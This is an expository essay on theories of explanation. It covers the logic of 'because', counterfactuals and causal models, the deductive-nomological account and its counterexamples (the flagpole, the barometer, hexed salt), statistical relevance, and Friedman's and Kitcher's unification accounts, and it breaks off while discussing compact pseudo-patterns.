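# What a good explanation asserts: causes, counterfactuals, unification and the logic of "because"

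## What does someone who says "because" claim?

To explain a fact is to say why it holds. People usually ask for an explanation with "why" and give one with "because", and the philosophy of explanation studies what they claim when they do so. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Alice comes home from a work trip, her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. Alice's tan is the explanandum, the fact that needs explaining. Her stay in Rome is the explanans, what she cites to explain it. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose 1948 paper shaped the modern debate, applied both words to sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). The encyclopedia's *Metaphysical Explanation* applies them to the facts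 themselves, which is easier when the explanation isn't written down.

People also explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why a decision was justified. Theories of explanation have mostly set those uses aside and dealt with why things happen, whether a single accident or a general regularity. They also assume that explaining differs from describing. A bird guide can describe a species accurately in every detail without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does.

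Philosophers disagree about what Alice has claimed. She may have meant, in shorthand, that her tan follows from general laws and facts about her trip. Or she may have fitted it into a pattern that covers many other facts, named a cause, or implied something about how she would look if she had stayed at home. Some philosophers add that how good her answer is depends on what Bob knows and wants to find out, and some explanations seem to cite no causes. The choice between these accounts matters to anyone who claims to have explained an AI model, meaning a trained system such as a classifier or a language model. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan, and an analyst says it did so because the applicant's income was low. A rule that the model rejects everyone below a certain income might fit every recorded decision even though the model ignores income and uses postcode, which happens to track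 income. If explaining means bringing many cases under one rule, the analyst's sentence may be acceptable, but anyone who takes it to name a cause will call it false, and can check by changing the income figure, leaving the postcode alone and running the model again.

### Evidence, causes and grounds

Speakers sometimes use "because" to give evidence for the main clause, not to explain it. *A Logic for ‘Because’* (Schnieder 2011) gives an example along these lines: "She must like Ann, because she typed Ann's script." That she typed the script is the speaker's evidence that she likes Ann. If either fact explains the other, she typed the script because she likes Ann.

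Schnieder lists three marks of this evidential use and warns that all of them are fallible. The main clause often contains a word such as "must", which signals an inference. A comma ideally separates the two clauses. Ordinary negation also changes the reading: "She doesn't like Ann because she typed her script" sounds like a remark about why she likes Ann. To reject the inference, one has to say that just because she typed the script doesn't mean she likes her. "Alice must have been somewhere sunny, because she is tanned" is a good inference, but without the "must" and the comma, the sentence suggests that the tan caused the trip.

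One can also treat the evidential sentence as explaining how the speaker is in a position to say that she likes Ann. That may well be right about the meaning of "because", but the sentence still doesn't explain why she likes Ann.

Explanatory uses of "because" can be causal or non-causal. When a puddle disappears because the surrounding air is warm, the explanation is causal, since the air acts on the water over time. Socrates's cloak has a colour because it is green, but nothing acts on anything here, since green is already a colour and the cloak is green and coloured at the same moment. Many philosophers call the cloak's being green a ground of its being coloured. A ground is a fact in virtue of which another fact holds, without causing it. Another well-known non-causal case is Xanthippe's becoming a widow because Socrates died.

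How are the causal and non-causal uses related? Schnieder sets out three possibilities and leaves the choice open:

- "Because" may be ambiguous, with a causal meaning and a non-causal one.
- It may have one meaning that picks out different relations in different contexts, much as "I" picks out different speakers.
- It may have a single general meaning, while explanation itself comes in several species. "Mammal" applies in the same sense to whales and bats.

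There is some linguistic evidence that "because" is ambiguous. *Ambiguity and explanation* (Shaheen 2017) applies a test for polysemy, where one word has several related senses, and reports that "because" has distinct causal and grounding senses. Jonathan Schaffer's position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, fits better with a single general meaning, since he holds that there is just explanation, which either causation or grounding can back. Alastair Wilson goes further and counts grounding as a kind of causation. A linguistic test probably can't decide between these views about the world, since a word may have two senses even when the things it covers work in much the same way. But the test still matters, because if "because" is ambiguous, a theory could be entirely right about tans and puddles and not apply to the cloak.

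### True and incomplete

Whichever kind of explanation a speaker gives, "because" is factive: "p because q" can be true only if both p and q are true. If Alice never went to Rome, her answer is false, even if a week in Rome would have accounted for her colour. The speaker also claims some connection between the two facts. Kennedy died, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but he did not die because it exploded. Even changing the emphasis, or replacing a clause with a necessarily equivalent one, can apparently make a true because-sentence false.

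The explanans rarely guarantees the explanandum. Schnieder notes that a roof can collapse because a tree falls on it, even though many roofs would have held. A complete explanation would have to mention the condition of the roof and the tree, gravity, and much else. The explanation in the widow's case is incomplete too, since Socrates's death would have widowed nobody if he had been single. Schnieder therefore requires only that the explanans be relevant to the explanandum, and admits that it is hard to say how incomplete an explanation can be and still be correct.

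David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, shows how much a causal explanation normally omits. His example is a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash, and so on back, perhaps without end. Lewis calls all the true information about this history the whole explanation, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know it or pass it on. If one person says "the cause" was the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's bad upbringing, they need not contradict each other, because they disagree about which part of the history matters most for some inquiry.

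Alice's answer is incomplete in this way. Nobody gets a tan in Rome during a week of rain, and she did not mention the weather. Bob fills the gap by inferring that it was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. Harding and colleagues observe that the same answer might be less useful to him if he already knew it had rained all week.

### Relations, texts and acts of telling

The word "explanation" has several senses. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, separates them using the example of Jon, a neuroscience teacher, and the action potential, the electrical pulse by which nerve cells signal. "Jon explains the action potential" describes an act of telling. "The flow of sodium and potassium ions explains the action potential" describes a relation among features of the world, which could hold even if no one had ever discovered it. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of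 equations for the voltage across a neuron's membrane, explains the pulse in the way a text does. Craver adds a fourth, slightly strained sense for the representation in Jon's head. As evidence that the senses are distinct, he points out that "Jon and the flow of ions explain the action potential" is a very odd sentence.

An act of explaining can succeed even when the explanation is false. Jon might teach his class that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, and the students might understand him and repeat it in the exam. He might also give an impeccable lecture that leaves everyone confused. Lewis, borrowing from Sylvain Bromberger, makes a related distinction between an act of explaining and a piece of explanatory information. One can ask how long the act took, or who first thought of the information.

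Craver gives priority to the relation in the world, because Jon's text is correct only if it matches what produces the pulse. He seems right about what makes the text correct. It is less clear that ions literally explain anything, since the sentence about them could be shorthand for what a good explainer would cite. Either way, the students' satisfaction is not evidence that what Jon told them is true.

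### Counterfactuals and the nearest worlds

Several accounts of "because" rely on counterfactuals, which state what would have happened had something been otherwise, such as "If Alice had not been in Rome, she would not have been tanned." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the difficulty of such sentences to Nelson Goodman's example of an unstruck match. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match is dry, that there is oxygen in the room, and much else. But the speaker cannot hold all the actual facts fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Adding a condition to the if-clause can also reverse the conclusion. If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, for example, it would not have lit.

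The most popular treatment, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. "If p were true, q would be true" holds when, of the worlds in which p is true, q is true in all those closest to the actual world. (If there is always a closer world in which p is true, and so no closest one, Lewis requires a world with both p and q that is closer than any world with p and without q.) In Alice's case, the closest worlds differ from ours as little as possible apart from her absence from Rome. If she in fact tanned in the Roman sun and never visited a salon, she stays away from salons in those worlds too, so she is pale in all of them and the counterfactual is true.

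Lewis first said that a world's closeness to ours is its overall similarity to ours. In 1975 Kit Fine raised a counterexample. Suppose that President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours than a world in which the war happens. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters for closeness. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread breaches of natural law, the second is to maximise the region of space and time that matches ours exactly, and the third is to avoid small local breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short-circuit world requires an extra small breach and gains only approximate resemblance, so it counts as less close. A coin toss raises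 a problem even for this ranking. You decline to bet, the coin lands heads, and a friend remarks that if you had bet on heads you would have won. The remark seems true, but it assumes that the coin would still have landed heads, and Lewis's ranking gives little reason to assume that.

### A causal model of the tan

Causal models put equations in place of the ranking of worlds. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix the value of each from other variables or from outside circumstances. In the one that Harding and colleagues build for the tan, A is 1 if Alice was in Rome and 0 if she was not. B is 1 if it was sunny there, C is 1 if she went to a tanning salon, and E is 1 if she is tanned. Outside circumstances settle A, B and C, and the remaining equation is

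E = (A and B) or C.

To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate whatever depends on it. Suppose Alice went to sunny Rome and not to a salon, so that A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 and therefore E = 1. If we set A to 0, B and C keep their values because neither depends on A, and E becomes (0 and 1) or 0, which is 0. On the interventionist reading, a counterfactual is true if its main clause is true after an intervention that makes its if-clause true. So Alice would not have been tanned if she had not gone to Rome, which is the same verdict as before.

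An intervention on E has no such effect on A. If strong sunscreen had kept Alice pale, E would be 0, but she would still have gone to Rome, so A would still be 1. The trip makes a difference to the tan but not the reverse, and the causal "because" runs in the same direction.

Setting a variable is also different from learning its value. If Bob can see the tan and then learns that Alice was never in Rome, he should conclude that she went to a salon, since nothing else in the equation would make E equal to 1. But this does not mean that she would have gone to a salon if she had missed the trip. Evidential uses of "because" report inferences like Bob's, while causal uses concern what would happen if a variable were set.

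The coin toss is not a problem for this method, because the coin's equation does not contain the bet. But most versions of the method handle only simple if-clauses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can understand the equations without already understanding counterfactuals.

Interventions also give an exact form to the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Five of the eight combinations of A, B and C leave Alice tanned:

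| In Rome (A) | Sunny there (B) | Salon (C) | What passes the but-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Rome and the sun, each on its own |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The salon |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The salon |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The salon |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

In the last row, Alice went to both sunny Rome and the salon. Either would have tanned her without the other, so nothing passes the test. Yet something surely caused the tan, and Harding and colleagues count Rome, the sun and the salon all as causes. If they are right, Alice can truthfully say "because I was in Rome" even though she would have been just as tanned without the trip.

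## Must an explanation derive the fact from a law?

Alice explained her tan without mentioning any law of nature. On the account that dominated the philosophy of science in the 1960s and 1970s, her answer is at best part of an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce a statement describing it from general laws and particular circumstances. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" means, roughly, lawful).

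Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment and then climbs quickly. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and expands too, much more than the glass did. The circumstances are that the tube is made of glass, is partly full of mercury and is standing in hot water. The laws govern how much glass and mercury expand when heated and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the circumstances and laws entail that the column will fall and then rise.

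Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
4. The explanans is true.

The third condition is redundant, as they admit, because anything that entails an observable fact is testable. In the fourth they require truth, not just strong evidence, because otherwise an explanation could be correct for a century and then stop being correct when new findings came in. It is more natural to say it was never correct.

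For a derivation with numbers, take a vertical flagpole 10 metres high on level ground, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. Therefore

shadow = height ÷ tan 30° = 10 ÷ 0.577 ≈ 17.3 metres.

The law is that light travels in straight lines, and the circumstances are the pole's height and position and the angle of the sun.

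Michael Scriven objected that many explanations need no law. "My knee hit the desk and that caused the inkwell to tip over" seems complete. Hempel replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that by saying "caused" the speaker tacitly claims that some law links such knocks to such spills. Without that claim, the speaker would only be reporting one event and then another. Scriven thought a law could justify an explanation without being part of it. Suppose a car's radiator burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a freezing night. The law that water expands when it freezes can justify this explanation to someone who doubts it, but the explanation was already complete. Examples probably can't settle the dispute, since both men could accept the law about water and still disagree about whether it belongs in the explanation.

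### Explaining as showing what to expect

Anyone who knew the height of the pole and the position of the sun could have worked out the length of the shadow before seeing it. Hempel and Oppenheim claim more generally that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. So an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" fails this test, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright. Hempel and Oppenheim regard such explanations as incomplete and doubt that people could always supply the missing parts.

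Many laws give only probabilities, however, and Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, extended the account to cover them. Suppose 95 percent of streptococcus infections clear up quickly with penicillin, and John Jones took penicillin for such an infection. We can't deduce from these premises that he recovered quickly, but they give a quick recovery a probability of 0.95. If he did recover quickly, then on this inductive-statistical account the premises explain his recovery because they make it highly probable, and they would not explain it if the probability were below one half.

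If Jones turns out to have had a strain that resists penicillin, a second argument, also with true premises, makes his recovery improbable, since few such patients recover quickly. Valid deductions never conflict in this way, because adding a premise cannot make one invalid. Hempel could not demand that we use everything we know, because by the time we ask for an explanation we normally know that Jones recovered. He instead required that the probability stay the same in any narrower group to which, as far as we know, Jones belongs, except groups defined by the recovery itself. Whether a statistical explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what people know at the time.

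### Derivations that explain nothing

The flagpole derivation also works in reverse. Given a 17.3-metre shadow and the sun at 30 degrees, the same law yields a height of 17.3 × tan 30°, or 10 metres. All four conditions hold again, but hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. The example, which comes from Sylvain Bromberger, shows that the conditions are not sufficient, since they don't determine which fact explains the other. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon suggests that the asymmetry arises because the pole causes the shadow, and not the other way round.

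Hempel did not want that remedy, because he hoped to analyse causation in terms of laws and so could not take it for granted in saying what an explanation is. In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, according to Salmon, he denied that all deductive-nomological explanations are causal. He even declined to require that the circumstances come before the event, although without such a rule one can "explain" a lunar eclipse by deducing it from the positions of the earth, sun and moon a week later. If explanations need not be causal, Hempel cannot reject the reversed derivation on the ground that a shadow doesn't cause a flagpole's height. He would need another reason, or would have to accept that the shadow explains the height.

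Bromberger, who was sympathetic to the account, tried to supply such a reason without mentioning causes. He thought that we ask why when something departs from a general rule, and that a correct answer draws on a true law that states the exception. For example, near the earth's surface, no simple pendulum swings with a period of two seconds unless its string is about a metre long. That is true, so the length can explain the period. To explain the length by the period, we would need "No pendulum has a string a metre long unless it swings with a period of two seconds", which is false, because a pendulum at rest can have such a string. But the proposal seems to depend on the wording. If the rule is only about pendulums that are swinging, the reversed law looks true as well. Salmon reports that Paul Teller's 1974 critique showed that the proposal fails even for the cases Bromberger had in mind.

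The barometer example counts against the claim that explanation and prediction share a structure. Suppose it were a law that a storm follows whenever the barometer reading drops sharply. The drop and the law would then entail the storm, so we could predict it, but the reading wouldn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Requiring the circumstances cited in an explanation to precede the fact explained would not solve the problem, since the reading drops before the storm. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the moon but could not explain them.

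In two other examples, the direction is right but the explanans is irrelevant. Someone waves a wand over a sample of table salt, puts it in water, and watches it dissolve. All salt hexed in this way dissolves in water, so we can deduce that the sample dissolves. A man takes his wife's birth control pills all year and does not become pregnant, and no man who takes the pills regularly ever does. Both derivations need their laws, as the second condition requires. If we delete "all hexed salt dissolves", it no longer follows that the sample dissolves. But the condition only tests whether this particular argument needs the law, not whether the hex made any difference to the salt.

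Hempel could deny that "all hexed salt dissolves" is a law, but he would need a definition of a law that excludes it, and such definitions have proved very hard to find. Hempel and Oppenheim require a law to be a true sentence of universal form whose terms do not refer to particular objects. "All hexed salt dissolves" appears to qualify. So does "no gold sphere has a mass greater than 100,000 kilograms", which Salmon asks us to suppose true in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. If it is true, it is an accident, since nothing in physics prevents anyone from making such a sphere. The same sentence about enriched uranium expresses a law, because uranium explodes at a far smaller mass.

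The last counterexample, from Scriven, concerns statistical explanation. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier stages went untreated. We explain a patient's paresis by the untreated syphilis. Yet only about 25 percent of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that they will not. The requirement that an explanation make the fact highly probable therefore wrongly excludes this explanation.

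High probability doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Salmon notes that almost all people who take vitamin C for a cold recover within a week, but the vitamin C doesn't explain their recovery, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway.

### Almost any law, almost any fact

These examples all rely on our judgements about what explains what, but a separate objection is purely logical. Hempel and Oppenheim had restated their conditions as a formal definition, and had noticed that a first version accepted far too much as explanation. For example, it let the law that all metals conduct heat well explain why Mount Everest is snowcapped. One consequence of the law is that the Eiffel Tower, if it is metal, conducts heat well. The cited "circumstance" is that if this consequence is true, then Everest is snowcapped. The circumstance is true because, in the logic they used, an if-sentence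 is true whenever its main clause is true. It entails that Everest is snowcapped when combined with the law, but not by itself.

To exclude such cases, they required that it be possible to verify the circumstance in a way that is compatible with the law and does not also verify the explanandum. Verifying a sentence, in their sense, means finding simple facts that entail it.

That was not enough. Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation*, proved several theorems to the effect that the definition makes almost any theory explain almost any particular fact. Salmon illustrates the idea of the proof with a theory that everyone is imperfect and the fact that Hempel is male. The derivation uses two further sentences:

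- A weaker theory: for any x and y, either x is imperfect or, if y is a philosopher, y is male.
- A circumstance: if Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male.

The weaker theory follows from the original one, since x is always imperfect. The circumstance is true because its main clause is. We can derive that Hempel is male by applying the weaker theory to Quine and Hempel. It implies that either Quine is imperfect, or Hempel is male if he is a philosopher. In the first case, the circumstance implies that Hempel is male. In the second, the circumstance implies that he is also male if he is not a philosopher, so he is male either way.

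The new requirement does not exclude this. If Quine were perfect and Hempel a philosopher, the circumstance would be true, and those two assumptions neither contradict the weaker theory nor entail that Hempel is male. They contradict the original theory, so the proof has to use the weaker one. Strictly, then, a consequence of the theory, rather than the theory itself, "explains" Hempel's sex. The problem remains, because human imperfection still has nothing to do with his sex.

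In *Explanation Revisited*, Kaplan (1961) traced the fault to the word "possible". Quine is imperfect, so nobody could ever verify the circumstance in the way described. Kaplan also found a simpler trick. Suppose all very cold rubber bands are brittle, and a certain warm band is brittle because it is old. "It is a very cold rubber band" is false, so it can't explain anything. But "It is a very cold rubber band, or it is brittle" is true, and together with the law it entails that the band is brittle. The definition therefore allows the law about cold to explain why a warm band is brittle, which defeats the purpose of requiring truth.

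Kaplan's repair permits only a list of simple true facts as circumstances, which excludes either-or sentences and if-sentences. Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. Salmon later treated the problem as a technical defect that Kaplan and Kim had fixed, but *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) had shown that a very similar trick works against Kim's version. Kaplan's version avoids the theorems of 1961, but it does not rule out the hexed salt explanation. The sample is salt, it is hexed, and it is in water. These are all simple true facts, and with the law they still entail that the sample dissolves.

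Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they could not define what it takes to explain a law. We can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a "law" that conjoins them with Boyle's law about gases, but this only restates Kepler's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim could not say in general how such a deduction differs from a genuine explanation, such as deducing Kepler's laws from Newton's, so they restricted their definition to explanations of particular events.

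### Relevance in place of derivation

Salmon's response to the salt and the pills was to give up the idea that an explanation is an argument. In the account he published as Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, what matters is whether the facts cited make a difference to the probability of the explanandum. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

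P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A).

Salt dissolves in water with the same probability whether or not anyone has hexed it, so the hex is irrelevant. Birth control pills are likewise irrelevant to why a man doesn't become pregnant, since he has no chance of pregnancy with or without them. Untreated syphilis is relevant to paresis because it raises the probability of paresis from almost zero, even though that probability stays low.

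To explain a particular case, we divide the population into groups with different probabilities, such that no further relevant factor divides any of the groups. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with strep infections, and that only penicillin and the type of strain matter:

| Patients | Number | Quick recoveries | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, strain not resistant | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
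| All others | 400 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Whole population | 1,000 | 620 | 0.62 |

Untreated patients and those with resistant strains form one group because their chances are the same. The explanation of Jones's quick recovery consists of the overall probability of 0.62, the probability in each group, and the fact that he belongs to the first group. The probability need not be high. If a patient in the second group recovers quickly, we explain it in the same way, although belonging to that group made a quick recovery less likely.

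It follows that Jones's quick recovery and the slow recovery of another patient in his group have the same explanation. Salmon accepted this. He argued that if the process is truly a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes the two patients, and we understand the unlikely outcome as well as the likely one. The encyclopedia raises the alternative that quantum mechanics explains only the probabilities of events, not the events themselves. On a similar view of paresis, untreated syphilis would explain a patient's 25 percent risk, which we can deduce from the statistical law, but not why this patient fell ill when most others did not. Someone who takes this view can keep deduction and drop the demand for high probability, but would have to leave many individual events unexplained.

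Statistical relevance does not account for the direction of explanation either, because whenever one factor is relevant to another, the second is also relevant to the first. In the table, 60 percent of all patients were treated for a non-resistant strain, but among those who recovered quickly the figure is about 87 percent (540 of 620). So quick recovery is relevant to having been treated for a non-resistant strain, just as the treatment is relevant to recovery. Likewise, the length of the shadow is relevant to the height of the pole.

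Adding variables helps in some cases. Real barometers sometimes stick, so we can compare days on which the air pressure was the same but the readings differed. On such days the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm, and Salmon's account rightly drops it from the explanation. But the same statistics would result if the barometer reading controlled the air pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. We know that holding the needle still would not prevent a storm, but we don't know this from those probabilities. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, recalls that around 1970 he had hoped to define causation in statistical terms alone, but that by 1980 this no longer seemed possible.

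### Direction, relevance and non-triviality

A rival account must therefore let the pole explain the shadow but not the reverse, and keep the barometer from explaining the storm. It must reject the hex and the pills even when the derivation is valid and every premise is true. It must also, as Kaplan states explicitly, not let every true theory explain every truth. An account can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Kaplan's own revision avoids triviality but allows the hex, while Salmon's probabilities exclude the hex but not the backward argument from shadow to pole. Philip Kitcher hoped to keep derivation and reject the backward argument because it belongs to a less unifying way of deriving facts. Those who think that explanations must name causes reject it because shadows do not cause flagpoles.

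## Does explaining mean unifying many facts?

Hempel and Oppenheim had left open why Newton's laws explain Kepler's when a conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's does not. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, suggested counting brute facts, the regularities we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws entail Galileo's law of falling bodies as well as Kepler's laws, so accepting Newton's laws leaves us with fewer brute facts. Accepting the conjunction does not reduce their number.

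Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, on which a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Before the theory, physicists had to accept three separate facts. The pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is proportional to its absolute temperature (the Boyle-Charles law), lighter gases diffuse faster (Graham's law), and each gas needs a particular amount of heat to warm by one degree. If physicists could derive only the Boyle-Charles law from the mechanics of molecules, Friedman argues, they would merely have replaced one brute fact with another. But they can derive all three, and the same mechanics also covers planets and falling bodies.

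The behaviour of the molecules need not be familiar. Most people are familiar with refrigerators without knowing why they work, and physicists explain the familiar phenomenon of refraction by citing electromagnetic waves, which are less familiar. We also don't need to explain why molecules obey mechanics. Critics had long complained that science only replaces one mystery with another, but Friedman replies that replacing three mysteries with one is progress.

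In *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, Mulnix (2011) reports an objection to this answer from the philosopher Eric Barnes. Barnes asks why deriving three regularities from an unexplained premise should make them less mysterious when deriving one does not. Mulnix replies that Friedman accepts mysterious premises. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the number of mysteries goes down only if a regularity stops being a mystery once we derive it.

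### How many laws are there?

Laws are hard to count because we can join four of them with "and" and call the result one law. We can also split a single law S into two sentences by taking some consequence P and writing "P" and "if P, then S". Friedman therefore counts only parts that are independently acceptable, which means roughly that we could have enough evidence for the part without having enough for the whole. Planetary observations support Kepler's laws without supporting Boyle's, so the conjunction of the two counts as at least two laws. But our only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that we believe S, in which case the split doesn't count.

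To test whether a law explains, we list its independently acceptable consequences and see whether adding the law to the list lowers the count. The laws of mechanics entail all three facts about gases, so adding them to a list of those facts lowers the count from three to one, if we follow Friedman in treating the laws as a single fact. Adding the conjunction "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law" to a list of its two halves leaves the count unchanged, so the conjunction explains neither half.

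Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that many explanations need several independent laws. His example, which Mulnix describes, is the law for a gas that expands without exchanging heat with its surroundings. Physicists derive it from the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics. These two laws are independent because different experiments support them, and neither yields the result alone. Friedman's definition requires a single law that can't be split into independent laws, so it rules out this good explanation.

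Salmon doubts that any fundamental law is unsplittable. Newton's law of gravitation, one of the most unifying laws in the history of physics, counts as three laws: one about pairs of astronomical bodies, one about an astronomical body and a small one, and one about pairs of small bodies. The planets provide evidence for the first, falling apples for the second, and Henry Cavendish's experiment with a torsion balance for the third.

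Kitcher concluded that Friedman had counted the wrong things. Newtonian physicists don't use many fewer laws than they derive, because each derivation also needs laws about the forces and masses in the system at hand. Kitcher was impressed that they use the laws of motion again and again, in derivations of the same form.

### Patterns of argument

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher counts forms of derivation, which he calls argument patterns. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, filling instructions and a classification. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, which are sentences with some of their non-logical words replaced by letters. The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, and the classification specifies which lines are premises and how the other lines follow.

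One of his examples comes from Mendel's genetics. Suppose we cross two tall pea plants, each with one parent from a pure tall line and one from a pure short line. Why should we expect a quarter of the offspring to be short? Each plant has two alleles (versions of a gene) for height, one from each parent.

| Schematic sentence | Filled in for the peas | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are two alleles, A and a. A is dominant and a is recessive. | The alleles are T (dominant) and t (recessive). | Premise |
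| 2. AA and Aa individuals have trait P, and aa individuals have trait P′. | TT and Tt plants are tall, and tt plants are short. | Premise |
| 3. The individuals have genotypes G₁, G₂ and so on. | Both plants are Tt. | Premise, which must fit the traits we observe |
| 4. An individual with alleles y and z passes y to any one offspring with probability ½. | Each plant passes on t with probability ½. | Premise |
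| 5. The expected distribution of genotypes is D. | TT ¼, Tt ½, tt ¼ | From 3 and 4, by probability theory |
| 6. The expected distribution of traits is E. | Tall ¾, short ¼ | From 2 and 5 |

An offspring is short only if it receives t from both parents, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. With different fillings, the same six lines show why two parents who each carry one recessive allele for albinism should expect a quarter of their children to have the condition. The filling instructions allow this substitution but would not allow us to replace peas with planets. The fewer substitutions a pattern allows, the more stringent it is. Stringency matters because a pattern that allowed any substitution would fit every argument, so we would learn nothing by finding it in many of them.

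Geneticists eventually found exceptions to line 4, which looks like the sort of law that Hempel thought every explanation needs. In meiotic drive, one allele gets into more than half of an individual's eggs or sperm. Kitcher accommodates this by replacing the ½ with a letter, and we fill in the probability for each case. Molecular biology also extends the pattern, since biologists can sometimes derive much of line 2 from DNA sequences. By this stage, the pattern is what makes the theory general. The theory still has plenty of local generalisations, such as the one about pea height, but no general law about how genes pass from parent to offspring.

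To decide which derivations explain, Kitcher starts from all the statements scientists accept at a given time. He considers every set of valid derivations that uses only those statements as premises, and identifies the patterns each set follows. A set unifies more if it yields more conclusions and if its patterns are fewer and more stringent. The set that does best overall is the explanatory store, and a derivation is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to the store. We can't apply a pattern selectively, so if we accept a derivation of the path of Mars, we must also accept an equally valid derivation of the same form for the path of Venus.

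Kitcher doesn't say how many extra conclusions would justify an extra pattern. He hopes that when two sets have different merits, some third set will combine them, but admits he doesn't know whether this is true.

He also accepts only deductive derivations as explanations, so he holds that quantum mechanics explains the probabilities of events but not the events themselves. If an electron has a 0.1 probability of passing through a barrier and a 0.9 probability of bouncing back, he denies that anything explains why it passes through, or even why it bounces back.

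### The flagpole and the solar system

Kitcher argues that we can't explain a flagpole's height by deriving it from the length of its shadow. Scientists already explain the sizes of things, from towers to mountain ranges and stars, by tracing how each thing came into being and what has happened to it since. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we used it in place of the usual pattern, we would lose conclusions, because an object in the dark has a size but no shadow. The hexed salt explanation fails for a similar reason, since chemists can already derive the dissolving of salt from its molecular structure, whether or not anyone has hexed it.

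A critic might reply that even a tower in the dark has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length if lit. Kitcher answers that, to cover the same cases as the usual pattern, we would also need to cite the disposition of a DNA molecule to leave a certain trace when coated and irradiated, and the disposition of an embryo's gut to cast a shadow when unrolled and lit. Only a long either-or predicate covers all these cases. Kitcher excludes it by requiring projectable predicates, roughly those that let us generalise from observed cases to new ones. Without this requirement, anyone could present two patterns as one. But the requirement makes the count of patterns depend on prior judgements about which similarities are real.

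The reply also relies on the two patterns differing in scope, but some backward derivations have as much scope as forward ones. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, concluded that unifying power could never yield the direction of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his objection for the solar system, treated as a closed Newtonian system. From the masses, positions and velocities of the planets today, we can derive where Mars will be in a year. From the same kind of information about next year, we can use the same laws to derive where Mars is today. Every forward derivation has a backward counterpart, so the two sets match in stringency, number of patterns and number of conclusions.

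We could treat the forward and backward derivations as instances of one pattern, which derives the state of the system at one time from its state at another. Kitcher's rule against using a pattern selectively would then require us to accept the backward derivations as explanations. We could exclude them by adding an instruction that the premises must describe the system at the earlier time, but requiring the later time instead would unify the facts equally well.

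Defenders of unification could accept the result and say that explanation has no direction in fundamental physics. As the encyclopedia points out, Kitcher can't easily do this, because he claims to recover our ordinary judgements about causes. Sansom and Shields (2018), in *Asymmetry in the unificationist theory of causal explanation*, argue that critics are wrong to treat the direction of explanation as something we can know a priori. They may be right, but a defender still has to find some fact about the planets that makes the forward derivations more unifying, and in this example the forward and backward derivations correspond one to one.

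### Compact descriptions

Another objection is that patterns that explain nothing can unify as well as explanatory ones. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) describes a general way to construct such patterns. For the peas, we collect every conclusion that the Mendelian pattern yields. We then adopt the one-step pattern "The expected distribution of traits is E; therefore, the expected distribution of traits is E", and allow its use only for those conclusions. This pattern is at least as stringent as Mendel's and yields the same results, but it derives each fact from itself.

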